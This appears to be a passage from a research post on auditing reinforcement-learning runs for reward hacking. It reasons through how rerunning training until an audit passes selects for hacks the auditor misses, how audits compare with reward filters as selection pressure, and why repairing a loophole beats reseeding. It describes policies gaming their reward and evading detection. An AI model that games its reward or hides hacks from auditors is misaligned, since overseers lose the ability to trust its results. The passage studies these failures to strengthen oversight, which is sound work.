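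This comparison included only hacked runs with one planted bias each, so it does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run, or how it would handle several biases at once. The agent also reports hacking without fixing it. Keeping it out of the reward does not guarantee its independence either, since judges that were not used in the reward still lost accuracy in Wong and colleagues' experiments.

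An audit is useful only if someone acts on it, but acting on it brings back some selection for hacks the auditor misses. Suppose 20% of training runs turn out honest, 70% end in hacks the auditor catches and 10% end in hacks it misses. A developer who reruns training until a run passes the audit will release a hacking model one time in three. That is much better than the 80% without an audit, but the chance that the released model has a hack the auditor misses rises from 10% to 33%.

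This pressure is much weaker than the pressure from a filter in the reward. Choosing one run out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits of information about the auditor, while a run of 500 steps with 16 outputs each supplies 8,000 rewards. The pressure grows the more often the audit influences training. If a program ran the audit every few steps and rolled the policy back whenever the auditor flagged a problem, the auditor would act much like a filter. Developers can limit this pressure by auditing rarely and by keeping another detector that nobody uses until training is over.

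After a bad audit, rerunning training with a new random seed selects for runs whose hacks the auditor misses, whereas repairing the loophole it found removes the reward for the hack. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy that had already over-optimised its reward model often failed to recover with further training, even after they improved the reward model. Starting again from the original policy was more reliable, though it threw away the earlier training.
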